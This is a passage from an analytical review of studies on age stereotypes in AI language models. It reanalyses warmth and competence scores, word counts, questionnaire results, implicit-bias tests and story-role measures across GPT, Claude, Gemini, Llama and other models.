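Hong and Choi used Welch's test, which checks whether several groups could all have the same average. They rejected that possibility for warmth (F(8, 5,662.3) = 67.68, p < .001) and for competence (F(8, 5,667.8) = 38.50, p < .001). But the test treats every sentence as an independent observation, and sentences from the same answer are not independent. For example, an answer that begins with a 70-year-old's love of family will probably mention it again.

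Dependence between sentences from the same answer cannot explain away the result. With nine groups of similar size and spread, the second number in the brackets is about 3.75 times the number of sentences per age, which gives roughly 1,500 sentences per age, or 15 per answer. When observations come in clusters of 15, F is too large by a factor of about 1 + 14ρ, where ρ is the correlation between sentences from the same answer. If ρ is 0.1, the F for competence falls from 38.5 to about 16. In the worst case, ρ is 1 and 15 sentences give no more information than one. F would then be about 4.5 for warmth and 2.6 for competence, still above the threshold of about 2.0 for significance at the 5% level.

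A more serious limitation is that the test shows only that the nine ages do not all share one average. Unusual scores for ten-year-olds alone would produce that result. For warmth, the youngest ages probably account for much of the result, since the two youngest scored lowest. For competence, the averages themselves are better evidence of a decline in old age than the test is, because they hold fairly steady from 30 to 50 and then fall at each step.

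The differences are also small for single sentences. Judging from the test statistics, age explains roughly 2% of the variation in competence between sentences and 4% of the variation in warmth. These small differences add up over a whole answer. If the sentences were independent, age would explain about a quarter of the variation in competence between answers, and less if they were not.

### The missing caveats

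Hong and Choi dropped the first and last sentences of every answer before scoring. Most answers opened and closed with remarks that did not describe anyone's personality, such as a reminder that "personality can vary widely among individuals, regardless of age". A critic could fairly object that this removed GPT-4o's warning against stereotyping.

However, the omission probably did not create the gap. If the reminders are equally common at every age, restoring them would add two similar sentences to about 15 others and shrink every difference between ages by roughly an eighth. The gap would shrink further only if GPT-4o warned readers more often, or more strongly, when writing about older people. It may have done so, and counting the reminders by age would help show whether it did.

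The caveats matter more for what a reader takes away. When asked about 80-year-olds, GPT-4o usually says that people differ, which the scores don't take into account. But about 15 sentences on what 80-year-olds tend to be like then follow, and one disclaimer may not outweigh them.

### Do all the older people sound alike?

Because the similarity between ages 70, 80 and 90 was high, Hong and Choi also claim that GPT-4o homogenises older adults. They connect this with the human habit of seeing the members of other groups as all alike. When KAIST, the Korean university where they work, announced the study, Koo (2026) reported in *Generative AI harbors subtle bias against older adults, KAIST study finds* that descriptions of people in their 70s and older were "particularly repetitive and uniform".

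The similarity figures compare average answers between ages, so they do not show that the answers about any one age are uniform. Suppose half the answers about 70-year-olds described someone sociable and half described someone shy, and the answers about 90-year-olds did the same. The averages for the two ages would match perfectly, even though the answers within each age varied.

Hong and Choi simplified the embeddings with principal component analysis before comparing the ages. This method normally begins by subtracting the average of all the texts, and the similarity then measures whether two ages differ from the average description in the same direction. This would explain why some pairs of ages score as low as −0.67, which would be odd for texts on the same topic in the same style. A score of 0.9 between 80 and 90 means that the two ages differ from the average in much the same way, not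 that their descriptions use nearly identical wording.

A researcher could test for uniformity without new data by comparing the 100 answers about 80-year-olds with each other, doing the same for 30-year-olds, and seeing which set varies less.

A smaller claim still holds, which is that GPT-4o distinguishes ages 70 and 90 much less than ages 30 and 50, though both pairs are 20 years apart. Many people's lives change a great deal between 70 and 90, so treating those decades as a single stage of life is a kind of lumping together, even if the individual texts are varied.

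### The same prompt in DeepSeek

In November 2025, Hong and Choi gave the same prompt to GPT-4o and the chat model of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to test whether results were specific to one model (*A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, 2026). Both models described people aged 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger groups, and gave them fewer ambitions and goals.

The two models described older people's warmth differently. GPT-4o called older people "accepting", "communal" and "tolerant", but also "cautious" and "vulnerable". DeepSeek used fewer positive words for warmth and more words that suggest low sociability, such as "quiet". Its scores also varied more. Hong and Choi suggest that the models' training data may differ, or that cultural differences may have entered during later training, but they did not test either explanation.

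DeepSeek portrays older people as both warmer and less sociable, which may mean that they come across as honest but withdrawn rather than as perfect grandmothers.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to GPT-4o, and it shows that GPT-4o still produced the pattern nine months after the first test. But the source is a one-page abstract without scores, so we cannot tell how large the gap in DeepSeek is or whether warmth again peaked at 40. The two studies also share a prompt and a scoring method. If the scoring model gives lower scores to any sentence about retirement or frailty, it will do so whichever chatbot wrote it.

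A separate problem is that the shared prompt requires a model to describe a personality from only an age, so any answer has to generalise about age. Using the same prompt for every age makes the comparison fair, but the question is still artificial. Hong and Choi acknowledge that other prompts may give different results.

### Messages addressed to seniors

Islam used a more practical task, in which GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 wrote 50-word messages encouraging a given reader, such as a man of 65 or over, to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The three models wrote only 48 messages in all.

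The odds ratios for warmth words in messages to seniors were 6.27, 6.31 and 3.41, which suggests that all three models used far more warm language with older readers. The ratios for all four age groups complicate this:

| Category and model | 18–24 | 25–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, GPT-4o | 1.54 | 4.50 | 12.12 | 6.27 |
| Warmth, Llama-3.3 | 2.79 | 4.35 | 10.47 | 6.31 |
| Warmth, Mistral-Large-2.1 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 6.99 | 3.41 |
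| Competence, GPT-4o | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.97 | 5.04 |
| Competence, Llama-3.3 | 1.44 | 3.94 | 0.49 | 2.60 |
| Competence, Mistral-Large-2.1 | 0.54 | 3.36 | 4.61 | 2.19 |

In all three models, the highest warmth ratio is for readers aged 45 to 64, although Islam writes that it is for seniors. Warmth also peaked in middle age in GPT-4o's personality descriptions. The competence ratios show no consistent decline with age, and GPT-4o's competence ratio is highest for seniors, the opposite of the stereotype.

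The reported ratios are also inconsistent with the published formula. Each ratio compares one group with the rest, so the four cannot all be above 1 or all below 1. Yet all four are above 1 for warmth in every model, and all four are far below 1 for words about coldness. The small constant in the formula cannot explain both results, so the ratios must have been calculated some other way. They may still rank the groups correctly, but their size means little.

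The warmth list is also a doubtful measure of warmth. It includes every word that begins with "support", "secur" or "safe", and the messages are about energy policy. One message that GPT-4o wrote for senior men contains three words from the list. "Supporting" and "support" refer to backing oil, gas and traditional energy, and "secure" describes home heating. If messages to older readers dwell on secure heating, this may reflect an assumption about what they worry about, but it is not an assumption that they are kind.

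The competence list has a similar problem. It includes "wisdom" and "experienced", which are plausible compliments for older people, but also "reliable", which counts toward competence even in the phrase "reliable energy sources". So GPT-4o's high competence ratio for seniors is weak evidence against the stereotype, just as the warmth ratios are weak evidence for it.

Even a perfect count would show only how the models address older people, not how they describe older people. A gentle tone could be part of benevolent ageism, but a writer can also be gentle with someone they consider entirely competent.

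Islam also ran a larger test, with 440 messages per model, 110 for each age group, in which each prompt also specified a region of the United States and a theme such as patriotism or health. In all three models, the nouns most typical of messages to seniors were closer in meaning to words about tradition than to words about innovation, and the opposite was true for young adults. GPT-4o's most distinctive adjectives for seniors included "dear", "loved" and "warm". The first two are affectionate, but "warm" may again refer to heating, since "winter" was among the most distinctive nouns.

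If models treated older readers as timid, they might also write to them less forcefully. Islam measured forcefulness with an index that combines verbs suggesting control, words of certainty such as "must" as opposed to "might", and direct instructions. GPT-4o was less forceful with seniors than with readers aged 45 to 64 (0.34 against 0.57, p = .028), while Mistral-Large-2.1 tended to be more forceful with seniors (0.32 against 0.10, p = .055). Llama-3.3 showed no reliable difference. The association of old age with tradition therefore seems fairly general, but the tendency to write less forcefully to older people does not.

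### Guessing who forgets things

Another kind of test is to ask a model questions without giving it enough information to answer them, and see which way it guesses. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on 1,648 prompts from BBQ, a set of questions that researchers often use to test for bias. Half of the prompts lacked the information needed to answer the question. In one of these, someone overhears a schoolboy and an older man talking in a park, and the question is who has trouble remembering things.

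The right answer is that nobody can tell, but GPT-3.5 chose the older man and made up a scene in which he paused mid-sentence, searching for words, while the boy patiently reassured him. The scene is a good example of the pitying stereotype, since it shows the older man failing and being treated kindly.

Dewan and colleagues found a stereotype or assumption about age in 411 of the 824 answers to ambiguous prompts. The four main subjects were:

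| Subject | Answers with a stereotype | Older person shown negatively | Younger person shown negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 175 | 105 | 0 |
| Physical and cognitive decline | 104 | 61 | 8 |
| Resistance to change | 73 | 41 | 0 |
| Work | 56 | 0 | Not stated |

Across the first three subjects, GPT-3.5 portrayed older people negatively 207 times and younger people 8 times. Four researchers read and coded the answers, so the result does not depend on a scoring model or the embedding method. The researchers agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

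The answers about work show a different pattern. When asked which of two people worked in tech, GPT-3.5 tended to describe the younger one as a software engineer and the older one as a lawyer, a senior financial analyst or a marketing executive. These answers place older people outside technology but don't portray them as bad at their jobs.

This evidence covers only competence, because Dewan and colleagues did not measure warmth. The prompts also introduce the stereotypes. When a model is asked about forgetting and guesses between two people, its answer shows the direction of its bias, but not how often it would mention forgetfulness unprompted.

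The model is also old. When Dewan and colleagues gave the ambiguous prompts to GPT-4, the share of biased answers fell from about 49% to 17%. This comparison counted an answer as biased if it picked either person, so the drop mainly shows that GPT-4 more often answered that it could not tell. Some of the answers that did pick a person still explained that memory or mobility declines with age. GPT-4 is itself several generations behind the models of 2026, and the remaining bias may not have lasted.

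### Other models and other languages

Questionnaires offer some support for the idea that models are kindly condescending. *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Ren and Song, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, and found that they expressed about as much benevolent ageism as human participants and significantly less hostile ageism. According to Sojib and colleagues, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found the same, though Zhang, Ren and Song also co-wrote that study.

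However, Zhang and colleagues also found that the models stereotyped older adults as high in both warmth and competence. This contradicts the claim that models consistently rate older people as incompetent. Someone who accepts the case could give up that claim and reasonably argue that a model's ratings differ from the assumptions it makes in practice, and that protective attitudes can coexist with compliments.

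There is evidence in Spanish as well as English. In *Lenguaje y estereotipos edadistas en sistemas de IA generativa conversacional*, Moreno-Fernández, Gómez-Camacho and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots to write about ten areas of older people's lives, such as family, work and finances. All six reproduced stereotypes, and their sentences tended to portray older people as passive and dependent, although Gemini and DeepSeek gave more balanced pictures. The chatbots also rated 48 statements on a scale from very inclusive to very discriminatory. They all had difficulty recognising positive ageism, such as patronising compliments, which presumably makes them more likely to write it. But Moreno-Fernández and colleagues did not ask for matching texts about younger people, who might also come across as passive in an essay about their finances.

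*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the widest range of models, 17 that accept images as well as text. The models responded to pictures while playing an older or a younger person. Playing an older person raised the share of descriptions with language about vulnerability from 11.0% to 21.4% and reduced the share with language about excitement from 15.7% to 6.4%. Language about memories rose most, from 3.7% to 31.8%, and it did so in all 17 models.

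When a model was told to play a retired person, with no age given, its ratings shifted from picture to picture much as they did when it played an older person (a median correlation of 0.75), and it talked about memories in the same way. Telling it to play a cautious person lowered the ratings of all the pictures and matched the older person's pattern less well (0.46). The models therefore seem to portray pensioners in a fairly specific way, as nostalgic and easily saddened. This is recognisably a stereotype, but being vulnerable in this way does not imply being less competent.

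### How much independent support there is

Not all of these studies are separate tests of the stereotype. Only Hong and Choi scored free descriptions of people of different ages on both warmth and competence, and they used the same prompt and scoring method in both papers. Dewan and colleagues avoided the scoring problem but tested an old model with leading questions. Islam's results on competence do not agree with either.

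The evidence supports the stereotype only in text written to describe what people of a given age are like. In these descriptions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek write kindly about people over 60 but present them as less competent than people in their thirties, largely by giving them fewer ambitions. The lower competence is better supported than the extra warmth, which disappears for GPT-4o when people over 60 are compared with 40-year-olds. The competence finding would be in doubt only if the scoring model lowered competence scores for older people by a similar amount when the sentences were otherwise identical, and nobody has yet reported that check for these texts.

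## The case that the gap is narrower or depends on the test

Even if all of Hong and Choi's measurements are accurate, "less competent" is arguably a poor summary of them, because GPT-4o portrays older people as less driven but not less able. The gap may also depend on the test, since models tend to rate older people as highly competent when researchers probe the models' attitudes more directly.

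### Fewer words for drive, but not for ability

Besides scoring sentences, Hong and Choi counted how many words in GPT-4o's descriptions appear in the stereotype dictionaries. Dividing their counts by the total number of words at each age gives these shares:

| Age | Positive ability | Negative ability | Positive assertiveness | Negative assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
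| 20 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 10.7% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 10.3% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| 70 | 9.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 80 | 9.2% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 90 | 8.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Positive ability words make up a larger share of the text at every age from 60 to 90 than at 30. Positive assertiveness words fall from 7.0% at 30 to 2.8% at 90, or from about ten per answer to four.

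Hong and Choi write that positive ability words make up over 8% of the total at every age and stay relatively stable, but their own table shows 6.1% at age 20 and 7.5% at age 30. The table's figures favor older adults in this comparison, because GPT-4o mentions young adults' abilities least.

The fall in assertiveness is also largest around retirement age. The share drops by 0.9 percentage points between ages 30 and 50, by 2.6 points between 50 and 70, and by only 0.7 points between 70 and 90. If GPT-4o were mainly describing declining abilities, we would expect the largest drop between 70 and 90. The pattern looks more like a change of subject, in which GPT-4o writes less about careers and goals.

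Nicolas and Caliskan distinguish how often a trait is mentioned (representativeness) from how favourably it is described (direction, calculated as positive minus negative words, divided by their sum). GPT-4o mentions assertiveness less often at 60 than at 30, but the direction is 0.86 at both ages. By 90 the direction has fallen to 0.49 because a quarter of the assertiveness words are negative, so the texts more often describe a 90-year-old as lacking drive.

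It is also unclear where the competence gap begins, because the word counts and sentence scores differ at age 60. If we add ability and assertiveness and subtract the negative words from the positive ones, the result is 14.0% at age 30, 14.6% at 60, 11.9% at 70 and 9.6% at 90. By this measure, GPT-4o describes 60-year-olds as no less competent than 30-year-olds. The sentence scores for competence, however, are highest at 30 and decline from 60 onwards. Both methods show lower competence at 70 and above.

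### Where the argument about ability weakens

Negative ability words are the main evidence against this reading. GPT-4o uses them once in its 100 answers about 30-year-olds, 20 times at age 60, and 111 times at age 90, or about once per answer. Positive ability words still outnumber negative ones by eleven to one at 90, but a single remark about a failing memory may influence a reader more than several general compliments.

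The positive ability words may also be less favorable to older people than their count would imply. The table does not list the words, but GPT-4o often credits older people with "knowledge and wisdom". If such words make up much of the count, GPT-4o may be repeating the stereotype of the wise elder. Sojib and colleagues note that assuming all older adults are wise can itself be reductive, and they connect this assumption with what the ageism researcher Palmore called positive ageism. An employer could think that older applicants are wise and still doubt that they can learn new software.

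Assertiveness has the opposite problem. Words such as "independent" count towards it, so some of its decline may reflect health rather than ambition. The rule that removed words shared by more than six ages could have distorted the counts for both ability and assertiveness, but it applied equally to both, so it doesn't obviously explain why only one of them fell so far.

Other tests do find older people portrayed as less able. Dewan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 repeatedly guessed that the older of two people was the one who was forgetful or struggled with technology. The narrower reading therefore best fits GPT-4o's descriptions of people in their sixties. For people of 80 or 90, "less driven, and occasionally less able" would be a more accurate summary.

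### Asking models about older people directly

Zhang and colleagues tested six models, all older than GPT-4o. The models rated older adults high on competence as well as warmth, which Zhang and colleagues call a reversal of the usual stereotype.

The models showed less hostility than people in both descriptive ageism (beliefs about what older people are like) and prescriptive ageism (beliefs about how they should behave, such as making way for the young). But they showed about as much benevolent ageism as people did.

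These ratings and Hong and Choi's results could both be true, though they seem to conflict. In Hong and Choi's study, GPT-4o's descriptions of older people also received positive competence scores on average. Those scores were low only compared with the scores for younger adults, and Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports no ratings of younger adults. For example, a model that rated older people 4 out of 5 for competence and 30-year-olds 4.5 would fit both studies.

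The models' high ratings differ from those of the American survey respondents, but part of the difference may come from the question. The respondents reported how society sees older people, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted to know the models' own views. People, too, might give kinder answers if asked for their own opinion.

Oddly, the models rated older people's competence highly but showed an ordinary amount of benevolent ageism, which assumes that older people need help. This may be because developers train chatbots to be helpful, so the models approve of offering help to anyone. Testing the models on the same statements about 30-year-olds would show whether their protectiveness is related to age.

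### ChatGPT on a scale for doctors

Huai Cheng, a researcher at a veterans' hospital in Minneapolis, gave ChatGPT a questionnaire that measures how medical staff feel about older patients. The questionnaire has six positive statements, such as "Most old people are pleasant to be with", and ten negative ones, such as "Treatment of chronically ill old patients is hopeless". Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

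In *DOES CHATGPT HAVE AGEISM?* (Cheng, 2024), an early version of ChatGPT averaged 4.1 on positive statements and 1.8 on negative ones. Cheng concluded that we should be comfortable trusting ChatGPT to give unbiased information about ageing. But in the same abstract, ChatGPT's total score is 2.68, significantly lower than the human score of 3.77, which would suggest a worse attitude.

The likely cause is a scoring error. Researchers normally reverse the negative items on such scales before averaging, so that strong disagreement with a hostile statement gets a high score. Without that step, ChatGPT's average is (6 × 4.1 + 10 × 1.8) / 16 = 2.66, almost exactly the published total. Reversing the negative items changes each 1.8 to 4.2 and raises the average to about 4.16, above the human figure. ChatGPT therefore probably did better than the medical staff, as Cheng's conclusion implies.

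Cheng and Vinge's *Geriatric Attitude of ChatGPT4.o and Its Evaluation by Social Workers* (2025) reports nearly the same scores for GPT-4o, 4.2 and 1.8. These scores were more favourable than the published scores of medical students, emergency residents and neurologists. Forty hospital social workers then rated their agreement with GPT-4o's answers. They clearly agreed with its answers to the positive statements (4.1 out of 5) but were close to neutral about its answers to the negative ones (3.2).

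These results are good evidence that ChatGPT rejects crude hostility towards old people. They show little about perceived competence, because the scale mostly measures whether old patients are seen as pleasant and worth treating. A doctor who pitied old patients, enjoyed their company and made all their decisions for them could get an excellent score.

### Changing the language of the prompt

The same questionnaire can give different results in another language. At a 2026 conference, researchers presented preliminary results from testing OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model on several established ageism scales in English and Chinese. They asked each question 100 times in each language and added no other cultural cues.

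GPT-5-mini expressed more ageism, both hostile and benevolent, in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, it also rated older workers substantially lower on competence, with only small differences in warmth and adaptability. Yet on a separate scale of attitudes to old people, its Chinese answers were slightly more positive and slightly less negative. They also placed more weight on adult children's duty to look after their parents. DeepSeek showed similar patterns, though effect sizes varied.

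A general tendency to agree more in Chinese could explain GPT-5-mini's higher scores for both types of ageism and for family duty, but not its lower score for negative attitudes. Differences in translation are harder to rule out, since a statement can sound harsher or more ordinary in one language than in another. If the result holds up, an English-language audit cannot establish how a model rates older workers' competence when prompted in Chinese.

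### Six chatbots in Spanish

In the Spanish study, Moreno-Fernández and colleagues considered 24 of the 48 sentences that the chatbots rated to be ageist. They also counted the positive and negative attributes of older people in ten texts from each chatbot, with these results:

| Chatbot | Ageist sentences recognised, out of 24 | Positive attributes per text | Negative attributes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
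| DeepSeek | 13 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT | 11 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| YouChat | 6 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini | 5 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

(The article prints 2.0 negative attributes for Gemini, but both the confidence interval beside it and the overall average imply 2.6.)

A chatbot's ability to recognise ageist sentences seems to have little relation to how it writes about older adults. Copilot recognised the fewest ageist sentences but also wrote the fewest negative attributes, while ChatGPT recognised many and wrote the fewest positive attributes. The differences in negative attributes were not statistically significant, and six chatbots are too few to establish that the two abilities are unrelated, but the results in the table don't support using one as a substitute for the other.

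The recognition scores also depend on some debatable decisions about which sentences are ageist. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues count "Our elders deserve respect" as ageist because of the possessive "our", but ChatGPT, YouChat and Perplexity rated it very inclusive. They count "Some old people are like children" as acceptable because it doesn't generalise about all old people, but all six chatbots rated it discriminatory. Many readers would probably agree with the chatbots on both sentences, so at least part of the low recognition rate may reflect reasonable disagreement.

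Copilot's rank also depends on what one counts. It wrote the fewest negative attributes but was the most likely to instruct older people, often using phrases such as "it is crucial to" and "it is essential". Moreno-Fernández and colleagues see this as a claim to authority over how older people should behave. Copilot would therefore be the best choice for avoiding insults, but perhaps not for avoiding condescension.

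The differences between topics offer some support for the argument about drive and ability. The chatbots mostly described older people's mental aptitude, personality and spirituality positively. Negative attributes were most common for finances, autonomy and work. This resembles the split in GPT-4o's English descriptions, and the result doesn't depend on Hong and Choi's dictionary because people coded the texts. The match is imperfect because the negative remarks about work included trouble adapting to digital technology, which is a matter of ability.

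### Can a model answer well and write differently?

Defenders of the original finding have a plausible reply to the questionnaire results. Developers train chatbots not to express prejudice, and an attitude scale makes the unprejudiced answer obvious. A request to describe an 80-year-old contains no such cue, so the model may fall back on associations it learned from ordinary text, even though it would reject them if asked.

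People can show a similar difference. Psychologists try to measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone sorts words when, for example, "old" and "unpleasant" share a response key. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the idea to models, which have no comparable reaction times. The model receives a mixed list of, for example, career and family words and assigns a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is the share of career words given the man's name, plus the share of family words given the woman's name, minus 1. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall pattern.

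Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, who created the test, examined 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 15 of them, including age, in models that showed little bias when asked directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast for transgender people in seven models, in English and Spanish. So there is good evidence that models can give unbiased answers and still make biased associations.

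Whether those associations affect a model's answer can depend on whether it reasons first, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word test to four families of models with and without reasoning:

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
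|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning sharply reduced bias in GPT and Claude but made no reliable difference in Gemini or Llama. The change in GPT is harder to attribute to reasoning than the change in Claude, because the GPT comparison used two separate models, GPT-4.1 and o3. These results are averages across all 15 stereotypes, so bias about age may have changed more or less than they suggest.

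Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for instance, often comes before words such as "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model family. This suggests that reasoning leaves a model's general associations in place but gives some models a chance to apply what they learned about prejudice in training. If so, we would expect a gap between stated views and ordinary writing in a model like GPT-4o, which Hong and Choi tested without a reasoning step.

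The comparison is limited because attaching names to a list of words also differs from ordinary writing. A biased score shows that an association exists, but not that it would appear in a description of an 80-year-old.

### Several tests on the same models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, checked whether ten bias tests agreed when given to the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They began with gender bias about occupations. Most tests detected bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were most biased (Kendall's W of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement).

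Guey and colleagues checked whether the tests disagreed because they were imprecise and the models were very similar. They added six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart. Several tests became more internally consistent, but they still didn't agree with each other. Guey and colleagues think it more likely that the tests measure different things than that they all measure one thing badly. If they are right, a good score on an attitude scale doesn't offset a bad score on free descriptions.

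For gender, the direction of bias depended on the task. The models' free descriptions of people followed male stereotypes, but the models tended to favour women when forced to choose between equal job candidates. Age did not follow this pattern exactly. The models leaned towards the younger candidate when forced to choose between an older and a younger one, but leaned the other way when they had to agree or disagree with paired statements about age. This fits the defenders' reply fairly well, because the models' decisions showed an age prejudice that they rejected when it was stated outright. However, a preference for younger candidates needn't come from a belief that older ones are less competent.

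Eight of the tests could be adapted to age, including BBQ, the question set that Dewan and colleagues used. The newer models nearly always gave BBQ's neutral answer on gender, but they still varied a good deal on age. Some leaned towards the stereotype and others against it, so the average was close to zero. A researcher who tested just one of these models could have reported bias in either direction.

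GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers to the hiring question about age, replying, for example, "I can't choose based on age". Claude answered nearly all of the equivalent questions about social class. Some models therefore seem to have learned to treat judging people by age as wrong, as the defenders assume in their reply.

Training against ageism may have only a limited effect. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026), in *Double standards of generative AI chatbots*, interviewed five popular chatbots to look for ageist and sexist stereotypes about people who use digital technology. The chatbots often declined to guess a fictional user's gender and warned about bias, but they readily guessed ages. They associated young users with creativity and older ones with tradition and limitation, and tended to offer "tips" to the young and "assistance" to the old. If models are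 less cautious about age than about gender, training specifically against ageism can't fully explain their polite questionnaire answers. General training to be pleasant might produce the same answers.

The reply explains how models could do well on questionnaires and still write stereotyped descriptions, but it doesn't establish that any particular model does both. The best test would give the same model both an attitude scale and an open request for a description, about both older and younger people, with reasoning switched on and off.

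### Which models researchers have tested

The evidence comes from models of very different ages, and the studies that measured warmth and competence most directly used some of the older ones:

| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Descriptions scored for warmth and competence (Hong and Choi) | GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model, in 2025 |
| Ambiguous questions about older and younger people (Dewan and colleagues) | Mainly GPT-3.5 |
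| Probes of attitudes to older adults (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B |
| Several bias tests adapted to age (Guey and colleagues) | Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Short stories (Sojib and colleagues) | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B |

Hong and Choi warn that their results may not hold for later versions of the models, which developers update often. GPT-4o showed the same pattern in November 2025 as in February, but that is not evidence about its successors. Models from the same period also differ too much to generalize from one to the rest.

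One study from October 2026 tests newer models on age, but by asking them to guess a writer's age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to match three exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Most of the models confidently attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult. This suggests that some recent models are confidently wrong about how people of a given age write, but the study used only three answers, and none came from an older adult.

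No one appears to have published an audit of how the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, describe older people. It is therefore unknown whether they still describe 80-year-olds as having fewer ambitions than 30-year-olds.

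## The case that the stereotype lies in roles and decisions

Hong and Choi's sentence scores and word counts both depend on how GPT-4o describes people. But a text can also convey a stereotype through who acts, who helps and who decides. Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) give an example about gender in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*. A story can state outright that women can't park, or it can show a man guiding a woman into a parking space when she hasn't asked him to. The second version has no trait word to count, but it still presents her as someone who needs guidance.

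On this view, researchers should measure agency (what a person does in a text), because trait words can suggest more or less of it than the person shows. A narrator may call a woman determined while her children make all her decisions. A man whom nobody would call assertive may still run his own life well.

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) counted roles in stories that five models wrote in 2023. Each story had two unequal parts, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one, and the researchers inferred the characters' race and gender from names and pronouns. Their subordination ratio divides a group's share of the weaker parts by its share of the stronger ones, so a ratio above 1 means the group more often gets the weaker part. In the school stories, the models gave the name Maria to the struggling student 13,580 times and to the star 364 times, a ratio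 of about 37. For John, the counts were 3,005 and 5,239, a ratio of 0.57.

The wording of these stories was often friendly. In one about work, a new employee called Priya "quickly learns the ropes" and becomes a valuable asset to the company. A measure based on word lists would probably rate her as competent. Yet across all the work stories with unequal roles, characters named Priya had the weaker role 490 times and never the stronger one. Shieh and colleagues did not study age, and the models they tested are long out of date, but their method is not specific to race or gender.

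### 594 stories about everyday life

Sojib and colleagues examined the roles given to older adults in November 2026. One of their prompts was "Generate a 500 word story about online banking for an older adult". Other versions ended with "a younger adult" or "a person". The prompts covered 22 subjects from economic life, careers, social life, civic life and technology. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B each answered every prompt three times, producing 594 stories, 198 for each of the three endings.

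Sojib and colleagues used embeddings to check whether the stories with no specified age were closer to those about younger or older adults. They also had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each story in a separate session and record the main character's age, who solved the central problem, and whether anyone who gave substantial help was younger, older or about the same age. The researchers themselves read roughly 140 of the stories about younger and older adults and looked for recurring themes.

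### Who appears when the prompt gives no age

The main character's median age was 30 when the prompt gave no age, 23 when it said "a younger adult" and 72 when it said "an older adult". Only 24% of the stories without an age in the prompt stated one, so Claude estimated most ages from details such as career stage. The median was also 30 among the stories that did state an age. Just 15 of the 198 characters were 60 or over, all from Gemini.

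Stories with no age in the prompt were also closer in their embeddings, on average, to stories about younger adults than to stories about older adults. For each story with no stated age, Sojib and colleagues took its cosine similarity to the same model's younger-adult stories on that subject and subtracted its similarity to the older-adult ones. The difference averaged +0.043. The size of that number means little by itself, but the difference was positive for 21 of the 22 subjects (all except current politics), which would be very unlikely by chance.

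Many of the topics, such as employment and career growth, belong to working life. That could explain why retired characters are rare, but not why only 6% of the characters were aged 40 to 59.

The age a model fills in can also depend on gender. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women appear younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference in the workforce. When ChatGPT wrote CVs for female and male names, it made the women 1.6 years younger on average, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*.

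Leaving older people out is a different fault from portraying them as incompetent, and Hong and Choi's study could not detect it because every prompt gave an age. The omission may still affect how models portray older people. If older characters appear mostly when a user asks for one, their stories are likely to focus on their age.

### Who helps and who solves the problem

Older main characters were about as likely as younger ones to get help from somebody (about 63% versus 60%), but their helpers were usually younger than they were. Younger people helped in about 55% of the older-adult stories, and people of a similar age helped in 8%. In the younger-adult stories, someone older helped 30% of the time, and a peer helped roughly another 30% of the time. The 55% figure alone is therefore not evidence that older characters were unusually dependent.

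The results for each model, with the younger characters' figure first and the older characters' figure last, are:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character solves the problem (younger / no age given / older) | 58% / 68% / 58% | 48% / 59% / 47% | 64% / 76% / 33% |
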